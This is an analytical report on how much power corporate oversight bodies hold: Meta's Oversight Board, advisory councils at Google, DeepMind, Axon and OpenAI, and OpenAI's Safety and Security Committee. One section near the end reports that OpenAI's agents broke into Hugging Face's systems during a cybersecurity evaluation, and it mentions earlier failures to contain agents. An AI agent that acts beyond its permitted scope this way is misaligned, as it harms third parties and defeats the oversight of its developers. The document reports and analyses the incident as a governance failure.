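The board led Meta to replace the indefinite suspension it had originally announced with a fixed-term one. The board also recommended a policy for crises, which Meta created in August 2022. But Meta still decided the central question of whether a former president should be able to use Facebook.

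Meta also kept much of the blame. Some lawmakers attacked the board for upholding the suspension, but a New York Times headline read "Facebook's 'Supreme Court' Tells Zuckerberg He's the Decider". If Meta had hoped to hand this decision to the board, it largely failed.

Douek calls the ruling an abdication of duty, because the company had set up the board to make this kind of decision. The board could look tough by criticising Meta's procedure without issuing an order that Meta might refuse to obey. But the board's choice had some merit. Meta had imposed a penalty that did not appear in its own rules, and if the board had invented a replacement, Meta would have had less need to write a rule and defend it. A board that always accepts the hardest decisions also makes it easier for a company to avoid them.

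This defence is weaker in some later cases. In July 2022 Meta asked the board whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19. About nine months later the board advised Meta to keep its policy for the time being and begin reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing, with help from a wider group of people. Meta had asked the board for help with that reassessment. In a dispute about nudity, the board also told Meta to develop criteria that respected human rights, but did not supply any.

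### Cross-check and the control of information

Cross-check is a system that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them. By 2021 it covered millions of accounts. During the Trump case, Meta misleadingly told the board that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. The board learnt the true scale after the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave internal documents to the press.

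The board's independent budget and its members' secure positions had not helped it discover this. It could ask Meta questions, but it had no right to search the company's records and did not know which answers to doubt. An accident investigator with the power to subpoena documents would have been in a much better position. Meta had also given the board incorrect figures on how often it exempted posts from its rules as newsworthy.

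The board publicly rebuked Meta and announced that it would meet Haugen. Meta referred the cross-check system to the board in late September 2021, after the press reports. Douek thinks the publicity about the misleading answers was a significant reason for the referral. If so, the board gained influence from the episode, because misleading an official oversight body made a bigger story than keeping quiet about an internal programme.

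In December 2022 the board made 32 recommendations about cross-check. The system had let harmful posts stay up for days while they awaited extra review, and sometimes for weeks or months when there was a backlog. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had allowed some users to escape enforcement. It changed how it chose and audited the accounts on the list and reduced the delays. Meta reported that, for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, the resolution time was 96% shorter than in the previous six months. This figure comes from Meta itself and leaves out a tenth of the tasks, which may include the slowest.

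Other problems with cross-check have since appeared. In October 2026 the co-chairs criticised Meta for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections. They could not explain why the account was not on the cross-check list, which would have guaranteed a human review before removal. They also thought that restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, should have gone to expert reviewers. Four years after its main report on cross-check, the board was still learning of failures only when the public did.

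### The policy change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations judged whether posts were accurate, with Community Notes, which lets users attach context to misleading posts. It also relaxed its rules on hate speech. These changes affected far more posts than all the board's rulings combined, but Meta did not consult the board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*.

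Meta broke no rule by not consulting the board, since it has no duty to do so before changing a policy. In April 2025 the board issued its first rulings since the announcement. It criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and called on the company to assess their effects on human rights, but the fact-checking programme in the United States stayed closed.

Later that year, Meta did ask the board for advice on a much narrower question. It had already released Community Notes at home without telling the board, and now asked what factors should lead it to leave a country out when expanding the system abroad, and how to weigh them. Engadget reports that Meta "respectfully" asked the board to avoid general criticism of the system.

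The board answered in March 2026 with *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. A note appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The board warned that governments or organised groups could manipulate this process, and that notes might appear too late in a crisis. It advised Meta to leave some countries out of the expansion, at least at first: those with repressive governments and weak civil societies, large disinformation networks, ongoing conflicts or persistent obstacles to internet access.

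The board accepted most of the limits Meta had set. It did not evaluate how well Community Notes worked in the United States, and its opinion "neither endorses nor opposes" the expansion. Meta had given it some overall figures in confidence, but not the detailed data it needed to judge the system's performance. Meta could still say that it had sought independent advice, even though the board could not publish a proper evaluation.

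But the board went somewhat beyond the question it was asked. It doubted that the notes could deal adequately with harmful misinformation, and board member Paolo Carozza told Engadget that notes and fact-checking could coexist. It also asked Meta to report every six months during the initial expansion on its criteria and how it had applied them to each country.

Meta's reply in its *Community Notes PAO* shows what partial adoption can mean. The company labelled the recommendation "implementing in part". It said it intended to update the board on "any criteria we consider" and would discuss the form of the reports as the expansion developed, but it did not commit to reporting every six months or to leaving out any particular country.

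In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before expanding further, but its co-chairs had not received the first report on Meta's criteria. They said that, in the board's opinion, some of the countries certainly had the risk factors. The report may not have been late, since the board had asked for one every six months during the expansion, but Meta had chosen the countries before the board could check how it was choosing them.

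The announcement also raised the possibility of replacing professional fact-checkers abroad. Meta wants Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The co-chairs objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work and that Meta had told the board the two programmes served different purposes.

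Meta supported its plans by reporting more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes in the United States, but these figures show little about whether the notes work. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only 0.036 notes per contributor, or about one for every 28 people. The low ratio might mean only that many people sign up and do little. Outsiders would need other data to learn whether the notes reduce the spread of false claims, and the board had asked Meta to make that data available before it expanded the programme.

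### What legal scholars make of the board

Douek concludes that the board has brought about real reforms and is more independent than early critics expected, but has gained respect too easily. The board needs Meta's cooperation and the public's approval, and it can win both by publishing opinions that look careful, asking for clearer rules and avoiding the most divisive questions. Journalists and academics then treat it as a serious institution, although nobody has shown that it makes online speech much better. This is the "empty promise" in the title of Douek's article.

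Douek compares the board to courts under authoritarian governments. A ruler may allow judges much independence in commercial cases, which reassures investors, and let them take responsibility for controversial rulings, while keeping anything that threatens the regime out of court. Such a court can both make some of the ruler's promises credible and deflect some blame. The comparison fits Meta's board quite well, since the company gave it strong protection within a narrow remit.

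Douek also finds the board's reasoning thin. In three cases about graphic images of war or violence, the board reached different conclusions about warning screens without properly explaining why. Its opinions are unsigned, so no member's reputation suffers when an opinion is poor. These faults make it harder for Meta's staff to apply a ruling to other posts, which reduces the ruling's practical effect.

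In *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* (2023), the legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Molly Land treat the board as a kind of human rights tribunal. This reasonably describes how the board argues, since it tests Meta's decisions against standards that international bodies developed for governments. Helfer and Land recommend that members write separate dissents, which would show where the standards are unsettled. They note that among international human rights tribunals, only the European Court of Human Rights has a budget close to the board's. In 2021 the court reviewed about 36,000 cases and the board reviewed 20, although the court quickly rejects most applications as inadmissible.

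Unlike the European Court of Human Rights, the board has no treaty behind it. A government that ignores the court breaks international law, while Meta would break a voluntary promise if it ignored the board. The board's legal language can make its authority look more secure than it is.

David Wong and Luciano Floridi, in *Meta's Oversight Board* (2023), give a more favourable assessment. They credit the board with making moderation more transparent, achieving reforms through its recommendations and being willing to overrule Meta. They also criticise its narrow jurisdiction, limited impact and lack of diversity, as well as Meta's control over how rulings apply to other posts. Their praise for the board's willingness to overrule Meta should be discounted somewhat, because Meta had often already conceded the cases it lost. But the board's refusal to drop the breast cancer case and its readiness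 to criticise Meta in public support their view.

Events since these assessments give further reason to pay attention to jurisdiction. Meta made its largest change in policy without asking the board, and it has not needed to defy the board's rulings or dismiss its members.

### Twitter's council and Europe's dispute bodies

Meta and the board hoped that other platforms would submit to similar oversight, but none has. Twitter had a much weaker body, the Trust and Safety Council, which it set up in 2016. By 2022 the council consisted of around 100 civil society groups and other outside experts, who advised Twitter on subjects such as harassment and child safety. They were volunteers and had no power over the company's decisions.

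Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Three members of the council publicly resigned that December, saying users' safety was declining. A few days later, Twitter dissolved the council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting with the company. The trust would make it harder for Meta to close the Oversight Board so abruptly, though a new owner could still stop answering the board's questions.

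The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives users a right to take moderation disputes to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Platforms usually pay the fees, and users pay little or nothing. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust.

Meta cannot abolish Europe's dispute bodies or choose their members, and it must deal with them in good faith. But their decisions are not legally binding, so Meta may decline to restore a post even after losing. By contrast, Meta created the Oversight Board voluntarily but has promised to obey its rulings on posts. If a platform ignores a dispute body's decision, European users still have the legal right to go to court.

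## Case histories of advisory councils at AI companies

Google, DeepMind, Axon and OpenAI promised their advisory councils much less than Meta promised its Oversight Board. All four councils could only advise, and the first three no longer exist.

### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The year before, thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google had responded by publishing principles for its use of AI. The council's eight outside members were supposed to help Google apply those principles to hard questions such as face recognition.

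Google's council never met and gave no advice. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) points out that Google wanted it to meet only four times a year and expected its members to work without pay. Google did not make clear which projects the council would monitor, to whom it would report or which executives would act on its recommendations.

Disputes over its membership ended the council. Google had appointed Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as well as Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. On 4 April Google closed the council and said it was going "back to the drawing board".

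Most of the blame went to Google for its choice of members, though James, in a Washington Post article, blamed hostile employees. The council did not protect the company and caused a new scandal.

Candelon and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to the council's vague role and recommend giving such bodies a veto over AI projects. Their advice may be good, but this case does little to support it. The employees objected to who was on the council, and would probably have objected more if James had been able to block their projects. The case is better evidence of the employees' power, since they got Google to reverse its decision in about a week.

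### DeepMind's health reviewers

DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014, began working with British hospitals in 2015. Its main health product was Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient might have a serious kidney injury. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for this work. New Scientist revealed the scale of the arrangement in April 2016.

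That year DeepMind appointed nine public figures, including the editor of The Lancet, to review its health business. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The reviewers were unpaid, but they could question DeepMind's staff and had a budget to hire outside experts. They published an annual report, so DeepMind could not keep their criticism private.

The first report appeared in July 2017. The reviewers had paid for a security test of Streams, which found only minor weaknesses. They criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear and thought DeepMind had done too little to involve patients and the public. In the second report, published in June 2018, the reviewers asked how independent DeepMind Health could be of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. They wanted DeepMind to explain its business model and warned that the company might gain too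 much power over the market.

DeepMind became more open about its agreements with hospitals, but the reviewers may not deserve the credit, because the company had published a new contract with the Royal Free in November 2016, several months before their first report.

In November 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would move from DeepMind into a new division, Google Health. DeepMind said the panel had been set up for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel came to an end. Its reviewers had warned about Google's influence five months earlier. Google did not have to overrule or dismiss them, because the business they reviewed no longer existed in its old form. The panel's budget and right to publish would have been more useful if DeepMind had also promised that any new owner would keep the panel.

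The panel took little of the blame for the data sharing, which had started before the panel existed. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law. The finding was formally against the Royal Free because it was responsible for the records. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules and said "we got that wrong".

### Axon's ethics board and face recognition

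Axon makes Tasers, police body cameras and software for storing the footage. It launched an AI ethics board in April 2018, while it was considering adding face recognition to its cameras. By the time of the board's first meeting, more than 40 civil rights, technology, media and privacy groups had written to it with their concerns, according to Fortune (2018). Axon had invited several civil liberties advocates to join, but most declined, some because they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

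The experts who did join had good access to Axon. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes members sending detailed questions to engineers and getting detailed answers. The chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended their meetings. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and promised to involve the board at the earliest possible stage of new products. But the board's purpose was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products".

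In June 2019 Axon's board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board wanted the technology to be far more accurate, and equally accurate across races, ethnicities and genders, before anyone deployed it. Axon agreed not to put face recognition on its cameras.

Smith had already come close to the board's position before this episode, which is often considered the board's greatest success. In August 2018 he told investors that the technology was not yet accurate enough for police cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board's advice may therefore have required little change from Axon at the time. Its main effect was probably to turn an executive's opinion into a public commitment, which was harder to abandon quietly.

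Axon also promised less than the board had asked for. The board wanted the company to stop developing face-matching products altogether, but Axon kept researching them in its laboratories.

Many people would have had trouble telling how much power Axon's advisory board had. A news report, *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), even described it as the company's board of directors, so a reader could reasonably have thought that the advisers were able to stop the product.

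The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers. These examples are more impressive than the face recognition decision if Axon had planned to do otherwise, but the evidence comes from the members themselves, who had an obvious interest in showing that their work had mattered.

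### The plan for drones armed with Tasers

In 2021, Axon told its AI ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser has a range of at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun. A remote Taser might let them keep their distance without killing anyone.

*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent over a year on the proposal. The board reviewed only the use it found most persuasive, replacing guns where an officer would otherwise be in danger, and designed a small trial with strict safeguards. A human would always control the weapon and could not fire it until a supervisor had confirmed that firing would be lawful. Police would need legislators' permission to use it, and Axon could disable the drones of any customer who misused them.

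The board also asked whether Tasers make police use force more often, and Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three studies provided evidence about cause. One found that Chicago police used force 10% more after they received Tasers, and their use of guns did not fall. Their use of force declined again after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found a 23% increase in use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but more aggressive officers may have volunteered for Taser training first. In the third study, officers in Las Vegas used Tasers instead of stronger force, but only in a training exercise.

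In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial, even with every safeguard in place. Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons to the company, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser-equipped drones for schools and other public places. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never considered this use of the drones, and it had warned Axon for years against the kind of constant surveillance the plan required. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

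Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Eight had voted against the trial, so at least one supporter of it also left. Being bypassed may have mattered more to some members than losing the vote.

Axon paused the programme at about the same time. Smith now called the school drone "an idea, not a product", according to Police Magazine. The resignations were probably one reason for the pause, but Axon also faced other pressure. The EFF (2022), a digital rights group, also thanked the many people who had objected on social media. Public opposition, including the resignations, stopped the programme within days, after private advice had failed to prevent the announcement.

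The pause did not last. In April 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In September the company told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had no product for sale.

The ethics board took little of the blame. A foundation that owned shares in Axon called the announcement "a tremendous failure of management's self-governance procedures" and asked shareholders to vote to end the project. The resignations showed publicly that the advisers had objected, so Axon could hardly shift the blame to them.

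### Axon's second council and the trial in Edmonton

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The council reviews a limited number of products a year. Axon calls it independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the new council, and Axon declined to make its members available for interviews. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

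In December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on body cameras. About 50 officers took part, with watch lists totalling 7,065 people. The officers did not learn of matches while on the street, and police analysed the results later at the station, Sentinel Colorado reported.

Smith defended the trial in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025). He described it as early research, said the technology had become much more accurate, and wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from our Ethics & Equity Advisory Council". He did not say what those insights were or whether the council had supported the trial, though a reader could easily assume that it had.

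Friedman thought Axon should publish its evidence that the technology had improved. Axon says distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Outsiders can't tell whether the company has met the old board's condition of equal accuracy, though it may have made great progress since 2019.

Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, and criticised them for starting before it was complete. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported in April that the commissioner was still reviewing the project and that the city's police commission had no objections. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the trial probably the riskiest police surveillance programme of its kind that she had seen in Canada. Critics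 directed their objections at the police and Axon, and hardly mentioned the second council.

### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and in August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death. In September the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into chatbots and children. OpenAI formally announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October.

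OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) that it had begun convening the council's experts earlier in the year, so the council was not simply a reaction to these events. But the post appeared on 2 September, a week after the lawsuit, when OpenAI had a strong reason to publicise the council.

The same post stated that the council would advise on products, research and policy, while "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". At least on paper, this kept responsibility with OpenAI rather than its advisers, but it also left OpenAI free to ignore their advice.

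OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings about sensitive situations and safeguards. Some of the experts had already advised on parental controls, including the tone of messages telling parents that a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI did not promise to show the council particular products before launch, publish its advice or respond to it. Such commitments would have been useful within hours of the council's introduction, when the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults.

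In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode". All the members opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to use it. One member referred to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to go ahead.

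The order of events gives some clues about what stopped it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces erotica for adults |
| January 2026 | The council unanimously objects, and work continues |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch, citing higher priorities |
| Later in March 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the council's objections |
| By 26 March 2026 | OpenAI shelves the plan indefinitely |
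| September 2026 | There is still no launch date |

The advice alone did not stop OpenAI, which kept working on adult mode after hearing it. The age checks were a more practical obstacle. At one point the checks mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million could have got through. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be perfect, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

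Employees and investors also had concerns about the social effects of sexual chatbots, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI itself said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The company was cutting back elsewhere too, and had started closing its video app, Sora, days earlier.

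The stated reason closely resembles the council's warning about emotional dependence, so the advice may have had a delayed effect. It may also have influenced investors more after a newspaper reported it. But the age checks, the investors' doubts and the wish to concentrate on other products would each have given OpenAI a reason to stop even without a council. The public evidence doesn't show which of these was decisive.

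OpenAI has also not formally cancelled the plan. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the restrictions on erotic content remained and that OpenAI had set no date for lifting them. If OpenAI revives the plan, how it handles the council's objections will be better evidence than the shelving was.

Adult mode never launched, so there was no harm for anyone to answer for. Critics still targeted OpenAI and Altman. The leak made the council look prudent and the company look reckless, roughly the opposite of what a company would want from a body meant to absorb blame.

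### Citing advisers after a harm

The most direct evidence of blame shifting would be a company telling a court or the public, after someone was hurt, that its advisers had approved the product. No AI company seems to have done this in a well-known case. But nobody appears to have searched court filings systematically, and many lawsuits settle before the company has to present a full defence.

In the Raine case, OpenAI shifted part of the responsibility to the user. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, in November 2025, it argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The arguments reported in the news did not depend on the expert council.

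English courts also rejected a claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million Royal Free patients. The judges did not think that every patient in so large a group had a viable case, a reason unrelated to the health reviewers' opinion of DeepMind.

Public statements come closer to shifting blame. OpenAI's post a week after the Raine lawsuit described the council and a network of more than 250 physicians. When seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, the company said it was working closely with mental health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses. In these statements, OpenAI cited experts to reassure the public about the future, but it didn't claim that they had approved the version of ChatGPT involved in the deaths. Smith also meant to reassure people when he mentioned Axon's second council, before anyone had alleged that the Edmonton trial caused harm.

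Companies may have a good legal reason not to cite their advisers in court. If the medicines company tells a court that its five advisers reviewed the assistant, the victim's lawyers will ask for everything those advisers wrote. If the panel had asked for two more months of testing, those documents would help the victim's case. Citing the panel in a press release is much safer because nobody can demand the documents. A few public statements are therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if their advisers had enthusiastically approved a product that later killed someone.

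### Resignation and leaks

The Axon resignations were effective partly because so many members left at once and because they could explain why. Their non-disclosure agreements covered unreleased products but allowed them to discuss anything Axon had made public, so they could criticise the drone once Smith had announced it. If Axon had gone ahead with the trial in secret, they could have resigned but could not have told anyone what the trial was.

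A company that wants its advisers to stay quiet could write a broader confidentiality agreement. People considering a board seat should probably examine the confidentiality terms more closely than the fee, because those terms determine whether they can warn the public about a product just before it launches.

Advisers can also use resignation as a sanction only once. Axon's former members lost access to its plans and engineers, and the company replaced their board with a more secretive one. Advisers who threaten to resign keep their access if the company gives way. But managers have to believe the threat, and they are less likely to if the advisers have already stayed on after several defeats. The Axon board admitted that the company had rejected its advice before. Its members may have been right to stay, since they were still winning some arguments, but Smith may also have concluded that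 they would accept another defeat.

The people who resign are usually the most critical. If two of the medicines company's five advisers leave over the dose tests, the remaining three will be easier to persuade, and the company can choose the replacements. A resignation may therefore weaken a council unless it draws enough publicity to change the company's decision. The mass resignation at Axon avoided part of this problem because the old board could not continue after it.

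Leaking lets an adviser object in public without resigning. Somebody told the Wall Street Journal about the meeting in January, though it isn't public whether the source was a council member or an employee. The story gave outsiders information that OpenAI had never promised to publish, and it appeared while the company was still deciding what to do about adult mode. But managers may show the council less after a leak, and readers can't easily check an anonymous account.

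Employees take greater risks than advisers, who usually have another job. OpenAI defended its dismissal of the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers denied being the source of a leak to the press. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, though OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. If employees are afraid to speak, advisers' work will suffer too, because advisers depend on employees to tell them what to ask about.

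### Cases that never became news

These four councils are not a fair sample. Reporters write about councils that collapse or quarrel with the company, and seldom about those whose advice managers follow without dispute. Suppose there are 100 councils, 40 of which have real influence. If 5% of the influential ones and 20% of the others end up in a public dispute, reporters will cover 2 influential councils and 12 powerless ones. Someone relying on that coverage would conclude that about 86% of councils are powerless, when the true figure is 60%.

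The bias can also run the other way. A council that never objects will not make the news either, nor will one that objects in private and accepts defeat. Without a list of all such councils, nobody can say which kind is more common among the unreported ones.

Confidentiality also hides successes. Axon's agreements let members discuss a product once the company made it public, but not one that never reached production. If members had persuaded Axon to abandon a dangerous product early, they would not have been allowed to tell anyone.

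## What governing documents give OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors. The advisory councils at Google, DeepMind, Axon and OpenAI had no comparable powers. But some of the documents that define these powers are secret, and the published ones do not make clear who has final authority.

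### How OpenAI's committee gained a veto

OpenAI's board formed its safety committee on 28 May 2024. Four directors led it, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees, such as the chief scientist and the head of security, also served on it (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and managers were helping to write that advice on their own safety practices.

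That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. The other members, also outside directors, were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. But OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches, and use its power to delay them, "along with the full board". This left unclear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors did not.

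The committee got firmer terms in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to restructure. OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan, so OpenAI negotiated with both.

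Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

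Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the main change was that somebody outside OpenAI could now enforce them. California can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. She told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter and sue if it had to. By Majone's reasoning, outside enforcement makes OpenAI's promise more believable than if only OpenAI could enforce it.

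### Information and the power to change the rules

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety. This access helps only if managers are open with the directors. Meta's Oversight Board also had a right to ask questions, but it did not learn the true scale of cross-check until a whistleblower came forward.

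The nonprofit can also demand staff time, research and access to models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the company disagrees about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This is a strong formal right, but the nonprofit does not seem to have used it to give the committee a staff. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

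The nonprofit's board gave the committee its current powers in a written consent in September 2024 and can presumably change them. The board must give California advance notice of any material change but does not need the state's permission. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would probably breach the memorandum, since OpenAI agreed that the committee would keep that power, but a narrower change might not. The nonprofit's control of the company also depends on a special class of shares, which its board could choose to give up.

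Most of the people who would make these decisions also direct the company. Before Paul Christiano joined, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six was D'Angelo, a safety committee member whose firm's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.

OpenAI has not published the 2024 consent or the contract that implements the committee's approval right, so outsiders don't know which questions managers must bring to it. Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier update that the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do as members. That definition stops the members from putting profit first, but it does little to show what the company must refer to them.

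### The delays Kolter described

The best public evidence of how the committee uses its power comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback.

If managers would otherwise have released those models sooner, the committee had some real power. How much power it had is harder to judge, because Not For Private Gain could find no details of when or why the committee used its authority. The lack of pushback may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays disrupted their plans very little. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait that let a competitor launch first would each count as one delay.

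Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, although the memorandum lets the committee require them. He may have chosen the word out of politeness, but a request that managers could decline would be weaker evidence of power than an order. There seems to be no public case of the committee refusing a release outright.

A delay at OpenAI does not by itself show that the committee was involved. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the administration made this request for GPT-5.6 over security concerns. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. The company's own safety framework can explain that pause, regardless of the committee's view.

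### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. Employees had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in late June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI's safety committee knew about this or about earlier failures to contain agents.

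The memorandum specifically mentions only the committee's power to halt releases, which would not have addressed this danger because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not yet tried to release them. The committee also oversees development, so it could probably have objected to how the company ran its tests, but the memorandum doesn't require managers to consult it before the release stage. If the committee first sees a model shortly before launch, it will be too late to prevent accidents during training or testing.

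OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. Outside directors normally do this, but a thorough investigation would also have to examine what the committee knew and did. An investigator who reported to neither the committee nor management would be better placed to judge that.

The committee has also lost some of the employees it relied on for information. OpenAI's head of safety left in July, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes that team as the third safety unit the company had taken apart. Earlier, when *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* appeared, only two of the five employees on the original committee were still in the same or similar roles. The secret contract determines whether the company needed the committee's approval to split up the team.

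State officials directed their anger at the company. Fifteen states were demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The committee seems to have taken little of the blame, although it was responsible for overseeing the company's safety practices. That could change if the lawsuit makes the committee's records public.

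### Christiano's appointment

Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The committee therefore has two members, Kolter and Christiano, who do not also have to act as directors of the company.

Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two such directors, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about a month before the deadline. California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" might exclude someone who joined later, though it would be odd to enforce the word that strictly.

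Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre for AI models. He is recusing himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he won't judge OpenAI's or its competitors' models for the government while helping to govern the company. As a result, the centre can no longer use one of its most experienced people for evaluations.

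### What Anthropic's trust can do

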